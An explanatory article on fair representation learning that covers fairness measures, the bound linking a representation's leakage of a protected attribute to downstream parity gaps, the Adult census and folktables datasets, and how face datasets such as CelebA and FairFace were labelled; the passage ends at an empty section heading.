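# Fair representation learning on census and face data: methods, protected attributes and evaluations

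## What it means to remove a protected attribute from a representation

Fair representation learning is a branch of machine learning that transforms data about people before it is used to train a predictive model. It aims to remove a protected attribute, such as sex, race or age, while keeping other information useful for prediction. A bank could then train a credit model on the transformed records by any method, and the model could not infer an applicant's sex from them. Most of the research uses census tables, in which each row describes one person, or collections of face photographs.

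X is the original record, either a row of the table or the pixels of a photograph. S is the protected attribute, which many papers call the sensitive attribute, and here it is either 0 or 1. Y is the target label that a later model should predict, such as whether a person earns more than $50,000 or whether a face is smiling. The encoder is the function that turns X into the representation, Z. A downstream classifier is any model later trained on Z, and Ŷ is its yes-or-no prediction.

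### Who makes the representation and who uses it

The idea grew out of online advertising. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) considered an advertising network that holds data on web users and a credit card company that decides which cards to show them. They trusted the network but not the company. Their remedy was a mapping from people to outcomes that treats similar people similarly, with a public measure of who counts as similar. In *Learning Fair Representations*, Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013) pointed out that such a measure may not exist and that the mapping did not extend to people outside the original data. They instead learned the mapping from examples, assigning each person to prototypes. They also set the goal still used today, which is for the encoder to preserve as much information about a person as possible except membership of the protected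 group.

*Provably Fair Representations* (McNamara, Ong and Williamson, 2017) divides the work among three parties. A data producer, such as a credit bureau, holds X and S and trains the encoder. A data consumer, such as a bank, receives only Z, adds its own labels Y from past loans, and trains a classifier. A regulator oversees the arrangement and, in *Learning Certified Individually Fair Representations* (2020), also chooses the definition of fairness. When a new applicant arrives, the bureau encodes the record and then the bank decides. The producer does not need to know what the consumer wants to predict.

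How much protection the producer needs to build into a representation depends on how it expects the consumer to behave. Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, distinguish an indifferent consumer, who wants accuracy and does not care about fairness, from an adversarial one, who sets out to discriminate. Since the producer cannot tell which kind of consumer it will have, *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (2024) counts a representation as fair only if every classifier over it is fair. This standard is demanding, and a single trusted party with access to everything could sometimes balance accuracy and fairness better. McNamara and colleagues call the shortfall the "cost of mistrust".

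### Why deleting the column is not enough

Deleting the column for S, an approach called fairness through unawareness, fails to remove S because other columns carry the same information. Adult, a standard benchmark of census data on 32,561 people, has a column for each person's relationship to others in the household. The values "husband" and "wife" in that column identify sex almost perfectly, so *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) drops it. The same study keeps marital status in a dataset of credit card customers, where the categories do not easily reveal sex.

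A postcode can act as a proxy for race, as "husband" does for sex. *10 Years of Fair Representations* (Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the correlation between ZIP code and ethnicity in the United States. Lenders who practised redlining refused services to whole neighbourhoods because of who lived there, and they did not need to record anyone's race to do so. The US Supreme Court had already addressed proxies for race in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, when it ruled against an employer that hired on intelligence tests and high school diplomas. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) recounts that these qualifications correlated strongly with race and that the ruling did not depend on the company having used race explicitly.

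Removing the one or two most obvious proxies does not solve the problem either, because many weak proxies can together identify the group. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan make this argument in the textbook chapter *Classification* using browsing history, where a visit to one website is slightly more common among women and a long list of such visits identifies sex well. If two groups are the same size and the average of a normally distributed feature differs between them by a fifth of a standard deviation, that feature alone identifies the group correctly 54% of the time. A hundred independent features like it identify the group correctly 84% of the time. A classifier trained without the column for S can therefore often infer S from the remaining features.

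Deleting the protected attribute can still make a model fairer. Höltgen and Oliver (2025), in *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*, found across several datasets that models without the attribute could be almost as accurate as models with it, and produce smaller disparities. One of their cases was a real model for assigning unemployed people to job training, which would have performed equally well and more fairly without the attribute. But deletion doesn't guarantee a fairer model, because the result depends on what the remaining columns contain.

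### Four measures

Two of the usual measures describe a classifier's predictions, and two describe how much Z reveals about S. The first is the demographic parity gap:

|P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 0)|

The parity gap is the difference between the shares of the two groups that receive a positive prediction, so zero means parity. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object that a lender could satisfy parity by choosing qualified applicants from one group and unqualified ones from the other, and that parity can rule out a perfect predictor. For example, in McNamara and colleagues' training data from Adult, 30.8% of men and 11.1% of women have the positive label, so a perfect predictor would have a parity gap of 0.197.

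Hardt and his co-authors proposed comparing the groups only among people with the same true label. Madras and colleagues turn this into a single number by adding two differences, which gives the equalized odds gap:

|P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, S = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, S = 0)| + |P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, S = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, S = 0)|

The first term compares the two groups' true positive rates and the second compares their false positive rates, so the gap is zero when the groups match on both rates, as they always do for a perfect predictor.

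When base rates differ between groups, a classifier whose predictions depend on Y cannot satisfy both demographic parity and equalized odds. Within a group, the rate of positive predictions equals the false positive rate plus the base rate times the difference between the true and false positive rates. Under equalized odds, both groups have the same true and false positive rates. If their base rates differ, their rates of positive predictions can match only if the true and false positive rates are equal, which makes the predictions independent of Y.

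Balanced accuracy measures how well some function h predicts S from Z:

BA(h) = ½ × [P(h(Z) = 1 | S = 1) + P(h(Z) = 0 | S = 0)]

Balanced accuracy is the average of the predictor's accuracy on each group, and 0.5 is chance. Averaging by group corrects for unequal group sizes. Men make up 67.1% of the Adult training data, so a predictor that always predicts "male" is right 67.1% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is 0.5. Some papers instead report the balanced error rate, which is one minus the balanced accuracy.

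The last measure is mutual information:

I(Z; S) = Σ P(z, s) × log₂ [P(z, s) / (P(z) × P(s))]

The sum runs over all combinations of values, and the result is the number of bits by which knowing Z reduces uncertainty about S. It is zero only when Z and S are independent.

### Two goals that are easy to confuse

Cerrato and colleagues distinguish two goals for a fair representation. The first is fair allocation, which means that a particular classifier, trained on Z for a particular task, distributes its positive predictions fairly. Researchers check this by computing a gap on Ŷ. The second is invariance, which means that nobody can recover S from Z by any means. Researchers check this with probes, which are models trained on the finished representation to predict S.

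Invariance is a much stronger property than parity for one classifier. If Z is independent of S, then so is everything computed from Z alone, and every downstream classifier has a parity gap of zero. But a zero gap for one classifier doesn't imply invariance, since a classifier that approves everybody has a zero gap even on raw data that includes the sex column. A low gap for one income model is therefore weak evidence about what a second consumer could do with the same representation. Cerrato and colleagues argue that invariance is the main selling point of fair representation learning, because better understood methods already exist for making one classifier fair. That seems right when the producer and consumer of the representation are separate parties.

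Even full invariance ensures parity but not equalized odds. When base rates differ, equalized odds would require hiding S separately among people with Y = 1 and among people with Y = 0. Full invariance also covers S only as the producer coded it. Dwork and colleagues give the example of a mapping that hides whether a person is HIV-positive. The mapping could still send everyone with AIDS, along with a matching share of HIV-negative people, to one set of outcomes. A company could then turn away everyone in that set while losing only a little of its HIV-negative business.

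### The inequality that links them

A simple result connects the two goals. For any downstream classifier g,

parity gap of g ≤ 2 × BA(h*) − 1

where h* is the best possible predictor of S from Z, judged by balanced accuracy. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2023), in *FARE*, state it in this form and trace it to three earlier papers.

The proof takes any classifier g and uses its output as a guess about S. Suppose g gives positive predictions more often to the group S = 1. Read each positive prediction as the guess "S = 1" and each negative one as "S = 0". The balanced accuracy of this guess is

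BA(g) = ½ × [P(g = 1 | S = 1) + P(g = 0 | S = 0)]

Since P(g = 0 | S = 0) equals 1 − P(g = 1 | S = 0), this becomes

BA(g) = ½ × [1 + P(g = 1 | S = 1) − P(g = 1 | S = 0)] = ½ × [1 + parity gap of g]

Rearranging gives a parity gap of 2 × BA(g) − 1 for g. If g favours the group S = 0 instead, the same equation holds after reversing every guess. No predictor of S has a higher BA than h*, so BA(g) is at most BA(h*), and the inequality follows. The bound is tight because a consumer who deploys h* as the classifier reaches it exactly.

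The proof assumes that g's only input about a person is Z, so it does not apply to a bank that already holds its customers' names or addresses. Madras and colleagues prove a corresponding bound for equalized odds by applying the same reasoning within each label. The gap is at most the sum of 2 × BA(h*) − 1 among people with Y = 1 and the same quantity among people with Y = 0.

Ratios between groups' success rates are harder to control than differences. Feldman and colleagues, who first linked unequal outcomes to the predictability of S, used the "80% rule" from American employment practice, which flags a selection process when one group's success rate is at most 80% of the other's. If the disadvantaged group succeeds at rate β, the other group's rate at this threshold is 1.25β. The gap is then β/4, and predicting S from the outcome has a balanced accuracy of ½ + β/8. For a job that accepts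 4% of disadvantaged applicants, this is 0.505. A highly selective employer can therefore break the rule using a representation from which even the best predictor of S performs very close to chance.

### A worked example

In an invented example, an encoder has three possible outputs, and the producer uses it to encode data on 600 men (S = 1) and 400 women (S = 0).

| Value of Z | Men | Women | Share of all men | Share of all women | Difference |
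|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 120 | 0.10 | 0.30 | −0.20 |
| 2 | 180 | 160 | 0.30 | 0.40 | −0.10 |
| 3 | 360 | 120 | 0.60 | 0.30 | +0.30 |

To maximise balanced accuracy, h* predicts the group with the larger share at each value, which is "woman" at 1 and 2 and "man" at 3. It is right for 60% of the men and 70% of the women, so its balanced accuracy is 0.65. The inequality then limits the parity gap of every downstream classifier to at most 2 × 0.65 − 1 = 0.30.

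With three values there are only eight yes-or-no rules, so the limit is easy to check. Approving nobody or everybody gives a gap of 0. Approving only value 2, or only values 1 and 3, gives 0.10. Approving only value 1, or only values 2 and 3, gives 0.20. Approving only value 3, or only values 1 and 2, gives the largest gap, 0.30. A bank whose model approved values 1 and 3 would report a gap of 0.10, while another user of the same representation could produce a gap of 0.30.

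The leak in the same table looks smaller when measured as mutual information, which is 0.077 bits, or about 8% of the initial 0.971 bits of uncertainty about S. A leak of this size is still compatible with a 30-point difference in approval rates.

The choice of probe also matters. There are more men than women at value 2, although a larger share of women than of men have that value. A probe that maximises ordinary accuracy therefore predicts "man" at value 2. It is right for 66% of people, but its balanced accuracy is only 0.60. Putting 0.60 into the formula gives 0.20, and a consumer who approves only value 3 exceeds that.

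The same problem applies to every probe less accurate than h*. Its balanced accuracy gives a lower limit on the worst possible gap, but the producer wants an upper limit. Inspection is enough to find h* when Z takes three values, but not when Z is the continuous, many-dimensional output of a neural network. In *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, Chouldechova and Roth (2018) warn that consumers may recover the protected attribute if their models are more powerful than those the producer used to hide it. One solution is a certificate, which is a proven upper limit on the gap that holds with a stated probability. Most published work instead relies on probes or on an adversary, a model that learns to predict S from Z while the encoder learns to prevent it from doing so.

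## The Adult census dataset and its replacements

To test whether a representation of tabular data hides S, researchers most often use Adult. This dataset, also known as Census Income, is a table of survey answers from 1994 in the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public archive of datasets. In *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) reviewed 558 articles on algorithmic fairness from 2014 to June 2021 and found Adult in 118 of them. The next most popular dataset appeared in 81. Zemel and colleagues helped make Adult a standard test when they tested their prototypes on it in 2013.

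### What the table contains

The records come from the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey that produces the official US unemployment figures. In March 1994 it reached more than 70,000 households and included an annual social and economic supplement. Trained interviewers questioned people at home or by telephone. Participation was voluntary, and people reported their own sex and race from a fixed list.

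Barry Becker of Silicon Graphics extracted Adult from these answers, and he and his colleague Ronny Kohavi donated it to the UCI Machine Learning Repository in 1996. According to the repository's entry, *Adult* (1996), Becker kept records with an age over 16, an income over $100, at least one hour of work a week, and a survey weight over 1. Because of the work requirement, the 48,842 remaining records describe working people rather than all adults.

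Each record has 14 attributes. Six describe the person and the household: age, sex, race, native country, marital status and relationship to others in the household. Five cover education and work: education level (recorded as both a category and a number), type of employer, occupation and weekly hours. Two more give capital gains and losses. The last is the survey weight, which is used to scale the sample up to the national population. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021) omits the weight because it isn't a characteristic of the person, as did several earlier studies. The target label is whether the person's income exceeds $50,000 a year.

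Type of employer, occupation or native country is missing from 3,620 records, about 7% of the total. Many researchers drop these records, leaving 45,222, with 30,162 for training and 15,060 for testing. Others keep all the records or do not explain what they did. *Where to Intervene?* (2026), a benchmark of fairness methods on synthetic data, lists 47,621 people, which matches neither the full dataset nor the set of complete records. Results on Adult from different papers may therefore be based on slightly different sets of people, so small differences between their scores mean little.

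### Who earns more than $50,000

By race, 85.5% of the people in Adult are White, 9.6% Black, 3.1% Asian or Pacific Islander and 1.0% American Indian or Eskimo, and 0.8% belong to a category called "other". The base rates differ sharply between groups:

| Group | Share of all records | Share of group with income over $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 66.8% | 30.4% |
| Women | 33.2% | 10.9% |
| Black people | 9.6% | about 12% |
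| People of all other races | 90.4% | about 25% |
| Everyone | 100% | 23.9% |

The overall rate comes from the dataset's original notes, reproduced in the University of Toronto's *The Adult dataset*. It rises to 24.8% among complete records. The rates for men and women follow from the 19.45-percentage-point difference reported in *FAHT* (2019), a paper on fair decision trees.

The share of each racial group above the $50,000 threshold depends on where that threshold falls in the income distribution. Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) found in *Retiring Adult* that $50,000 was the 76th percentile of income overall, the 88th among Black people and the 89th among women. The median income in the United States at the time was $26,000. Fabris and colleagues write that 93% of Black people in Adult fall below the threshold, but the percentile for Black people implies about 88%.

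Such a high threshold makes some poor models look good. A model that predicts "under $50,000" for everyone is right for 76% of people and has a parity gap of zero. The best of the 16 learning algorithms in the original notes was right 86% of the time. Useful accuracy on Adult therefore spans only about ten points, and a fair model with 80% accuracy has lost more than half of that range.

Machine learning models often perform worse on historically disadvantaged groups, but Adult's $50,000 threshold reverses this pattern. A logistic regression that Ding and colleagues trained on Adult was right for 85% of people overall, 91.4% of Black people and 92.7% of women. Most of that apparent advantage comes from the base rates, because always predicting "under $50,000" is already right for about 88% of Black people and 89% of women. Anyone who judged fairness by comparing accuracies would conclude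 that the model favours women.

Adult also has more obvious faults. Its records are more than thirty years old, and its race column puts Asian people and Pacific Islanders in one category. People tend to under-report their income in household surveys, so the income label contains errors. The Census Bureau also capped capital gains at $99,999 to protect respondents' anonymity.

### Tracing the records to their source

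Researchers could not study the effect of the threshold with Adult alone, because it gives each person's income only as above or below $50,000. Ding and colleagues therefore looked for the original records. Adult's documentation identifies the source only as a "1994 Census database", which could describe several Census Bureau products.

The documentation of KDD Census-Income, a larger table that Kohavi also helped to create, led Ding and colleagues to the annual supplement of the Current Population Survey. KDD Census-Income has 299,285 records from 1994 and 1995. Its label is similar to Adult's but uses total income instead of adjusted gross income. In Le Quy and colleagues' cleaned version, only 10.0% of the men and 2.5% of the women are above the income threshold.

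The supplement has more than 400 variables, and Adult's documentation gives none of their names. Ding and colleagues worked through Adult one column at a time:

1. They searched the survey for variables that might correspond to the column.
2. They translated each candidate's codes into Adult's codes by hand.
3. For every row of Adult, they looked for a survey record that agreed with it on the candidate and on all the columns they had already matched.
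4. They accepted the candidate only if every row had an exact match.

This procedure identified 13 of the 15 columns, counting the label. Native country matched almost perfectly once they treated Russia and Guyana as "unknown". They never found an exact match for the survey weight, so they could not apply Becker's condition on it, which probably explains why their reconstruction has 49,531 people, 689 more than Adult. The close match on everything else is good evidence that they found the right source. The reconstruction also includes each person's income in dollars.

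### Moving the threshold

Ding and colleagues used the incomes to make a series of datasets that differed only in the income threshold, which ran from $6,000 to $70,000. On each one, they trained gradient boosted trees, which add up the predictions of many small decision trees. They measured the model's accuracy, the parity gap between men and women, and the difference between men's and women's true positive rates.

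They then applied three interventions meant to eliminate the parity gap. Zemel and colleagues' method changes the representation before training. Agarwal and colleagues' method imposes a fairness constraint during training. Hardt and colleagues' method adjusts a trained model's predictions separately for each group.

Even without an intervention, accuracy and both measures of unfairness changed substantially as the threshold moved. The same people and columns can therefore yield a large or a small violation, depending on the threshold chosen.

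How well the interventions appeared to work also depended on the income threshold. Enforcing parity reduced accuracy much more when the threshold was near $25,000 than near $50,000. With the method that works during training, enforcing parity produced increasingly large differences in true positive rates as the threshold rose. At the highest thresholds, so few people had the positive label that the estimates of true positive rates were too uncertain to rank the methods.

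Class balance probably explains part of the difference in lost accuracy. The easiest way to reach parity is to discard information until the model predicts the same thing for everyone. This model is still 76% accurate with an income threshold of $50,000, but only about 50% accurate with a threshold near the median. A method that discards too much information can therefore lose less accuracy on Adult than on a more balanced task.

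Ding and colleagues chose the settings of Zemel and colleagues' method for the $50,000 threshold, so some of the method's variation at other thresholds may come from settings that did not suit them. This limits what the experiment shows about the method, but it does not affect the results for the model without any intervention, which are enough to show that the choice of threshold matters.

### Folktables

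Ding and colleagues built datasets to replace Adult from the American Community Survey, which goes to about 3.5 million US households a year. Federal law requires people to answer it. Their software package, folktables, turns the survey's public records into five prediction tasks. The last two columns of the table give the accuracy of always predicting the more common label and the accuracy of gradient boosted trees.

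| Task | What the model predicts | Who is included | Records in 2018 | Constant prediction | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | Income over $50,000 | Workers over 16 with an income of at least $100 | 1,664,500 | 63.1% | 79.7% |
| ACSPublicCoverage | Has public health insurance | People under 65 with an income below $30,000 | 1,138,289 | 70.2% | 78.5% |
| ACSMobility | Same address as a year ago | People aged 18 to 35 | 620,937 | 73.6% | 75.7% |
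| ACSEmployment | Has a job | People aged 16 to 90 | 3,236,107 | 56.7% | 78.5% |
| ACSTravelTime | Commute longer than 20 minutes | Workers over 16 | 1,466,648 | 56.3% | 65.0% |

These record counts come from a January 2022 revision. The first published version gives lower counts for every task except ACSMobility, and later papers may cite either set.

Each task covers all fifty states and Puerto Rico for each year from 2014 to 2018, giving 255 datasets per task. Every task includes age, race and sex. Users can define new tasks or change the income threshold. The tasks differ in difficulty. On ACSMobility, the trees are only two points more accurate than a constant prediction, so a fairness method has almost no accuracy to lose.

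ACSIncome uses one relationship code for both husbands and wives, so its relationship column does not identify sex by itself the way Adult's does. An encoder for fair representation learning still has to deal with weaker proxies for sex, such as occupation and working hours.

### Shift between states and over time

Adult is a single national sample from one year, so researchers cannot use it to test whether a method that works in one place would work in another. Ding and colleagues tested this on ACSIncome, measuring the parity gap between White and Black people. They first trained and tested a separate model in each state. Zemel and colleagues' method cut the gap by ten points in some states and by almost nothing in others. Hardt and colleagues' method lowered accuracy by less than one point in some states and by nearly five in others.

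They then trained models in California, Texas, Indiana and New York and tested each one in all the other states. Accuracy and the parity gap could rise or fall, and a model adjusted to have no gap in its home state could have one elsewhere. The same problem can affect a representation, because the limit of 2 × BA(h*) − 1 on the parity gap depends on how well Z predicts S in a particular population. A data producer who measures the leak in California can't assume that the limit also holds for a data consumer in Texas.

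Results were much steadier over time. Models trained on national data from 2014 became slightly less accurate on each later year up to 2018, but their parity gaps hardly changed. This held with and without the interventions. However, four years is a short period, and Ding and colleagues leave open why the gaps varied less between years than between states.

A producer also has to choose which population to apply a method to. When Ding and colleagues adjusted predictions separately in each state, national accuracy was 80.2%; with a single national adjustment, it was 79.2%. The gap was below one percentage point in both cases. When they used Zemel and colleagues' method, the gap was 14.0 points state by state and 16.6 points nationally.

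Ding and colleagues argue that newer and larger datasets do not eliminate disparities. In the reconstructed data from 1994, the true positive rate was 11.5 percentage points higher for White people than for Black people. In ACSIncome for 2018, the difference was 14.8 points. They attribute this to persistent social inequality, but using the same $50,000 threshold in both datasets weakens the comparison. Incomes rose over those 24 years, and the share of people above the threshold grew from 24% to 37%. Their own experiment shows that moving the threshold relative to people's incomes can change the measured gap even if society stays the same.

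### A prediction that nobody acts on

Folktables offers more recent data, far more of it, and an income threshold that users can change. A more basic problem remains, because the income task still predicts a fact about a person rather than a decision made about them. People gain nothing when a model predicts that they earn more than $50,000, so a parity gap on this task doesn't measure unequal access to a benefit, as a gap in loan approvals would. The other four tasks have the same limitation, and for ACSMobility it isn't even clear which prediction should count as favourable.

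*A survey of bias in Machine Learning* (2020) defends the income task on the grounds that predicting income could help to assess the credit risk of loan applicants. This is not very convincing, because a lender can usually ask applicants for their income and needs to predict whether they will repay. Fabris and colleagues call the task contrived and advise scepticism towards broad real-world claims based on Adult.

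Ding and colleagues intend their datasets for comparing methods and fairness criteria, which they distinguish from research into inequality itself. Census data has advantages for this purpose because its columns are correlated in ways that an invented dataset might not reproduce. They also acknowledge that all their data come from the United States.

### Three other tabular datasets

German Credit covers 1,000 people who received loans from a bank in southern Germany between 1973 and 1975, and its label is whether they repaid on time. Many papers use sex as the protected attribute, but Fabris and colleagues point out that single men share a code with women who were married, separated or divorced, so nobody can reliably recover sex from the data.

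Heritage Health contains the medical records of about 50,000 patients. *FairContrast* (2025) describes the task as predicting the Charlson Comorbidity Index, a measure of a patient's risk of dying within ten years.

The COMPAS dataset describes defendants in Broward County, Florida, and comes from an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica into racial bias in a commercial tool for predicting reoffending. The main objection to it as a benchmark is that its label records new arrests within two years, not new offences. If the police arrest one racial group more readily, a classifier can look fair on the data and still be unfair.

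### Adult in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use Adult. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025), a review of fairness research in software engineering, counted 48 uses of Adult, 37 of German Credit and 30 of COMPAS. Those counts include older work, but new papers use Adult too. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026), which compares methods for reducing bias, uses only those three datasets. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) uses the same three and a bank marketing dataset, and *FairContrast* tests its method on Adult, German Credit and Heritage Health.

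Other recent papers use both Adult and census data from folktables. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) uses Adult, COMPAS and two of the folktables tasks. *Where to Intervene?* includes the Utah portion of ACSIncome and moves the income threshold to the median there, $38,000, which avoids the imbalance in Adult's labels. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses 120 tasks from the American Community Survey as its main test. It includes Adult, COMPAS and German Credit only among 12 additional tasks, to check that the results do not depend on one survey.

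*Bias Begins with Data* (Simson, Fabris and colleagues, 2025) introduces the broadest alternative, FairGround, a collection of 44 tabular datasets with software for preparing them. The software sets explicit defaults for handling missing values, coding protected attributes and splitting the data into training and test sets. Researchers who use the same settings will avoid the confusion over which version of Adult a paper used. The collection is still far from global, as nearly 60% of the datasets come from the United States.

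Simson and colleagues used it to check how far the results of fairness research depend on the choice of data. They combined the datasets with different protected attributes to get 136 test cases, and ran seven fairness methods and an ordinary logistic regression five times on each. No method was consistently best, and the rankings changed considerably from case to case. Many interventions changed a score by no more than 0.01. A method that outperforms others on Adult may therefore do worse than them on other data.

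They also looked for dataset properties that could predict how well each method would work. How accurately the other columns predict the protected attribute mattered for all seven methods, though less for the one that trains against an adversary. In Adult, sex is very easy to predict unless researchers remove the relationship column, so results on it may generalize poorly to data in which the protected attribute leaks only through many weak proxies.

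*Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (November 2026), a study of the advice people receive on how to change an unfavourable decision, ran its experiments on 36 of FairGround's 44 datasets. The calculations needed a lot of computing power, so it left out six datasets because of their size and used reduced versions of the five folktables tasks. Some FairGround datasets are closer to real decisions than Adult is, but they have their own limits. Ricci, which concerns promotions at work, covers only 118 people, and the loans in German Credit are half a century old.

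## The face datasets and how their labels were made

People who answer a census survey report their own sex and race, but in face datasets annotators or algorithms assign both from a photograph, and usually the target label too. Mistakes and opinions in both S and Y can therefore affect a fairness test. The face datasets that recur in this research are CelebA, LFWA, UTKFace and FairFace.

### Where the pictures and labels came from

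Liu, Luo and colleagues built CelebA from CelebFaces, an existing collection of celebrity photographs, in *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (2014). It has 202,599 images of 10,177 people, or about 20 per person. Each image has 40 true-or-false labels, such as Smiling, Wearing Hat and Pointy Nose. The Male and Young labels serve as protected attributes, and there is no label for race. Liu and colleagues write only that a "professional labeling company" assigned the labels. They do not describe its instructions or report how often its annotators agreed.

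Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) examined a sample of 10,136 CelebA images in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*. Of these, 44% are labelled Male, 74% Young, 56% Attractive and 50% Smiling. Each image in the sample duplicates another, so the shares in the full dataset may differ slightly. Some labels are rare. Dataset Ninja, an online directory of image datasets, counts 8,499 images with Gray Hair (4.2%) and 4,547 with Bald (2.2%).

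LFWA applies the same 40 labels to Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a collection of 13,233 newspaper photographs of 5,749 people. Sources disagree about how it was labelled. Liu and colleagues credit the same labelling company, but *A Survey of Deep Facial Attribute Analysis* (2018) reports that they converted LFW's existing attribute scores into yes-or-no values automatically. *Logical Consistency and Greater Descriptive Power for Facial Hair Attribute* (Wu, 2023) reports that most of those older attributes came from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The difference matters because only 5 of 76 LFW attributes were more than 90% accurate when three people checked them for *MAAD-Face* (2020). An extended version of LFWA, called LFWA+, adds race and other labels.

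UTKFace has over 20,000 images of people aged 0 to 116. Its labels cover age in years, gender (male or female) and race (White, Black, Asian, Indian or "Others"). The paper behind it, *Age Progression/Regression by Conditional Adversarial Autoencoder* (2017), used 10,670 images, about 3,000 from two older face datasets and the rest from web searches for terms such as "baby" and "15 years old". According to AICIP, the research group that distributes UTKFace, an algorithm called DEX estimated the age, gender and race labels and one person checked them. A model that matches these labels is therefore partly reproducing DEX's estimates.

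Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) built FairFace because such collections had few non-White faces. They assembled 108,501 images, mainly from Flickr. They first labelled 7,125 random faces to estimate the racial mix of each country's pictures, then adjusted how many they drew from each country. Once they had enough White faces, they stopped sampling from the United States and Europe. The labels cover two genders, nine age bands and seven race groups: White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino. They started from US census categories but dropped Native Americans and Pacific Islanders because they found too few examples.

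They labelled each face in four steps:

1. Three Mechanical Turk workers judged its race, gender and age group.
2. If at least two agreed, their answer became the label.
3. If all three differed, three new workers tried, and the researchers discarded the image if they could not agree either.
4. A model trained on the resulting labels made its own predictions, and the researchers rechecked every image on which it disagreed with the workers.

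This is the most careful procedure of the four, but discarding disputed images removes some of the faces that are hardest to classify, so models may look more accurate on FairFace than they would be on an unfiltered set of faces. The last step also misses any mistake the model learned from the workers.

| Dataset | Images | Source of pictures | Source of labels | Usual protected labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
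| CelebA | 202,599 | Celebrity photographs | Labelling company | Male, Young |
| LFWA | 13,233 | Newspapers | Labelling company or converted older scores | Male, Young |
| UTKFace | Over 20,000 | Older datasets and web searches | Algorithm, checked by one person | Gender, race, age |
| FairFace | 108,501 | Mainly Flickr | Crowd workers, with model-assisted checks | Gender, race, age |

The groups are unevenly distributed in most of these datasets. Kärkkäinen and Joo labelled the race of 3,000 random faces from each face dataset that lacked race labels, and found that collections of celebrities and politicians were mostly White. They describe FairFace as well balanced across its seven race groups, but *Exploring Vision Language Models for Facial Attribute Recognition* (2024) found it imbalanced by race and age after merging its nine age bands into five. Imbalances in the datasets affect the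 models trained on them. When Kärkkäinen and Joo tested gender classifiers on new images, the one trained on LFWA+ was 32 percentage points less accurate on women than on men, while the difference was under one point for the one trained on FairFace.

Licences also limit who can run a test and whether others can repeat it. Kärkkäinen and Joo used only pictures whose Creative Commons licences permit commercial use, so a company could evaluate a product on FairFace. AICIP restricts UTKFace to non-commercial research and promises to remove an image if its owner asks, so studies from different years may use slightly different versions. Because all four datasets reuse existing pictures, researchers generally cannot check the labels against how the people pictured would describe themselves.

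### From labels to fairness tests

With CelebA and LFWA, researchers choose one of the 40 labels as the target and another as the protected attribute. The most common pair is Smiling and Male, which *FAIRSPLIT* (Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues, 2026) uses to test a method for separating protected information from the rest of a representation. *Unbiased Model Prediction Without Using Protected Attribute Information* (Majumdar, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) uses Male and Young as protected attributes on both datasets, with targets that include Attractive. *FineFACE* (2024) uses 13 targets that it calls gender-independent, including black, blond, brown and gray hair. *AIM-Fair* (2025) uses Young as the protected attribute in one experiment and as the target in another.

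UTKFace and FairFace label only age, gender and race, so both Y and S must come from those three. A typical test predicts gender and compares accuracy across races, or predicts whether someone is above a certain age. UTKFace gives ages in years, which allows any age cut-off, while FairFace gives age bands, so the cut-off must fall on a boundary such as 20 or 30. CelebA's Young label has no stated age limit. As with the income threshold in Adult, the cut-off sets the base rates and so affects the measured gap. Researchers also simplify race, as when *AIM-Fair* reduces UTKFace's five categories to White and not White.

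Some studies make the test harder by creating a correlation between Y and S. *AIM-Fair* trains on a skewed sample of 20,000 CelebA images. With Smiling as the target and Male as the protected attribute, ordinary training gave 88.2% accuracy overall but 70.1% on the worst-performing subgroup. With Young as the target, the figures were 77.7% and 42.0%. Because the imbalance is artificial, the disparity on the original data could be much smaller.

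None of these tasks decides who gets a benefit, so a parity gap on Smiling does not measure unequal access to anything, and neither does one on Adult's income task. The datasets are still standard, though. *CIFA* (2026), a method for finding subgroups on which face models perform badly, uses CelebA, UTKFace and FairFace.

### "Attractive" is an opinion

A photograph usually shows if someone is wearing glasses, but attractiveness depends on who is judging. When Wu and colleagues asked two people to label 1,000 CelebA images independently, the two disagreed about Attractive on 377 images and about Eyeglasses on only three.

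CelebA's own labels are more consistent than that. Wu and colleagues found 5,068 pairs of images showing the same face in the same photograph, often edited differently. The Attractive label differed in 482 pairs (9.5%). The labelling company therefore seems to have applied a fairly stable standard, though other people may not share it.

Models can learn this standard. Liu and colleagues' network matched CelebA's Attractive labels 81% of the time, whereas Wu and colleagues' two annotators agreed with each other only 62% of the time. The network had learned the taste of CelebA's labellers, and it may have relied on cues such as cosmetics, since Liu and colleagues noticed that it associated Attractive closely with Heavy Makeup.

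This makes fairness results on Attractive hard to interpret. If the annotators preferred younger faces, a model that reproduced their labels perfectly would have an equalized odds gap of zero between age groups, because equalized odds measures errors against those labels. Demographic parity does not use the labels, but it would require the model to call equal shares of young and old people attractive, and there is no obvious reason why that would be correct. Results on Attractive can still show whether a method removes a correlation between two labels, but not whether its predictions are fair to the people pictured.

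### How many of CelebA's labels are wrong

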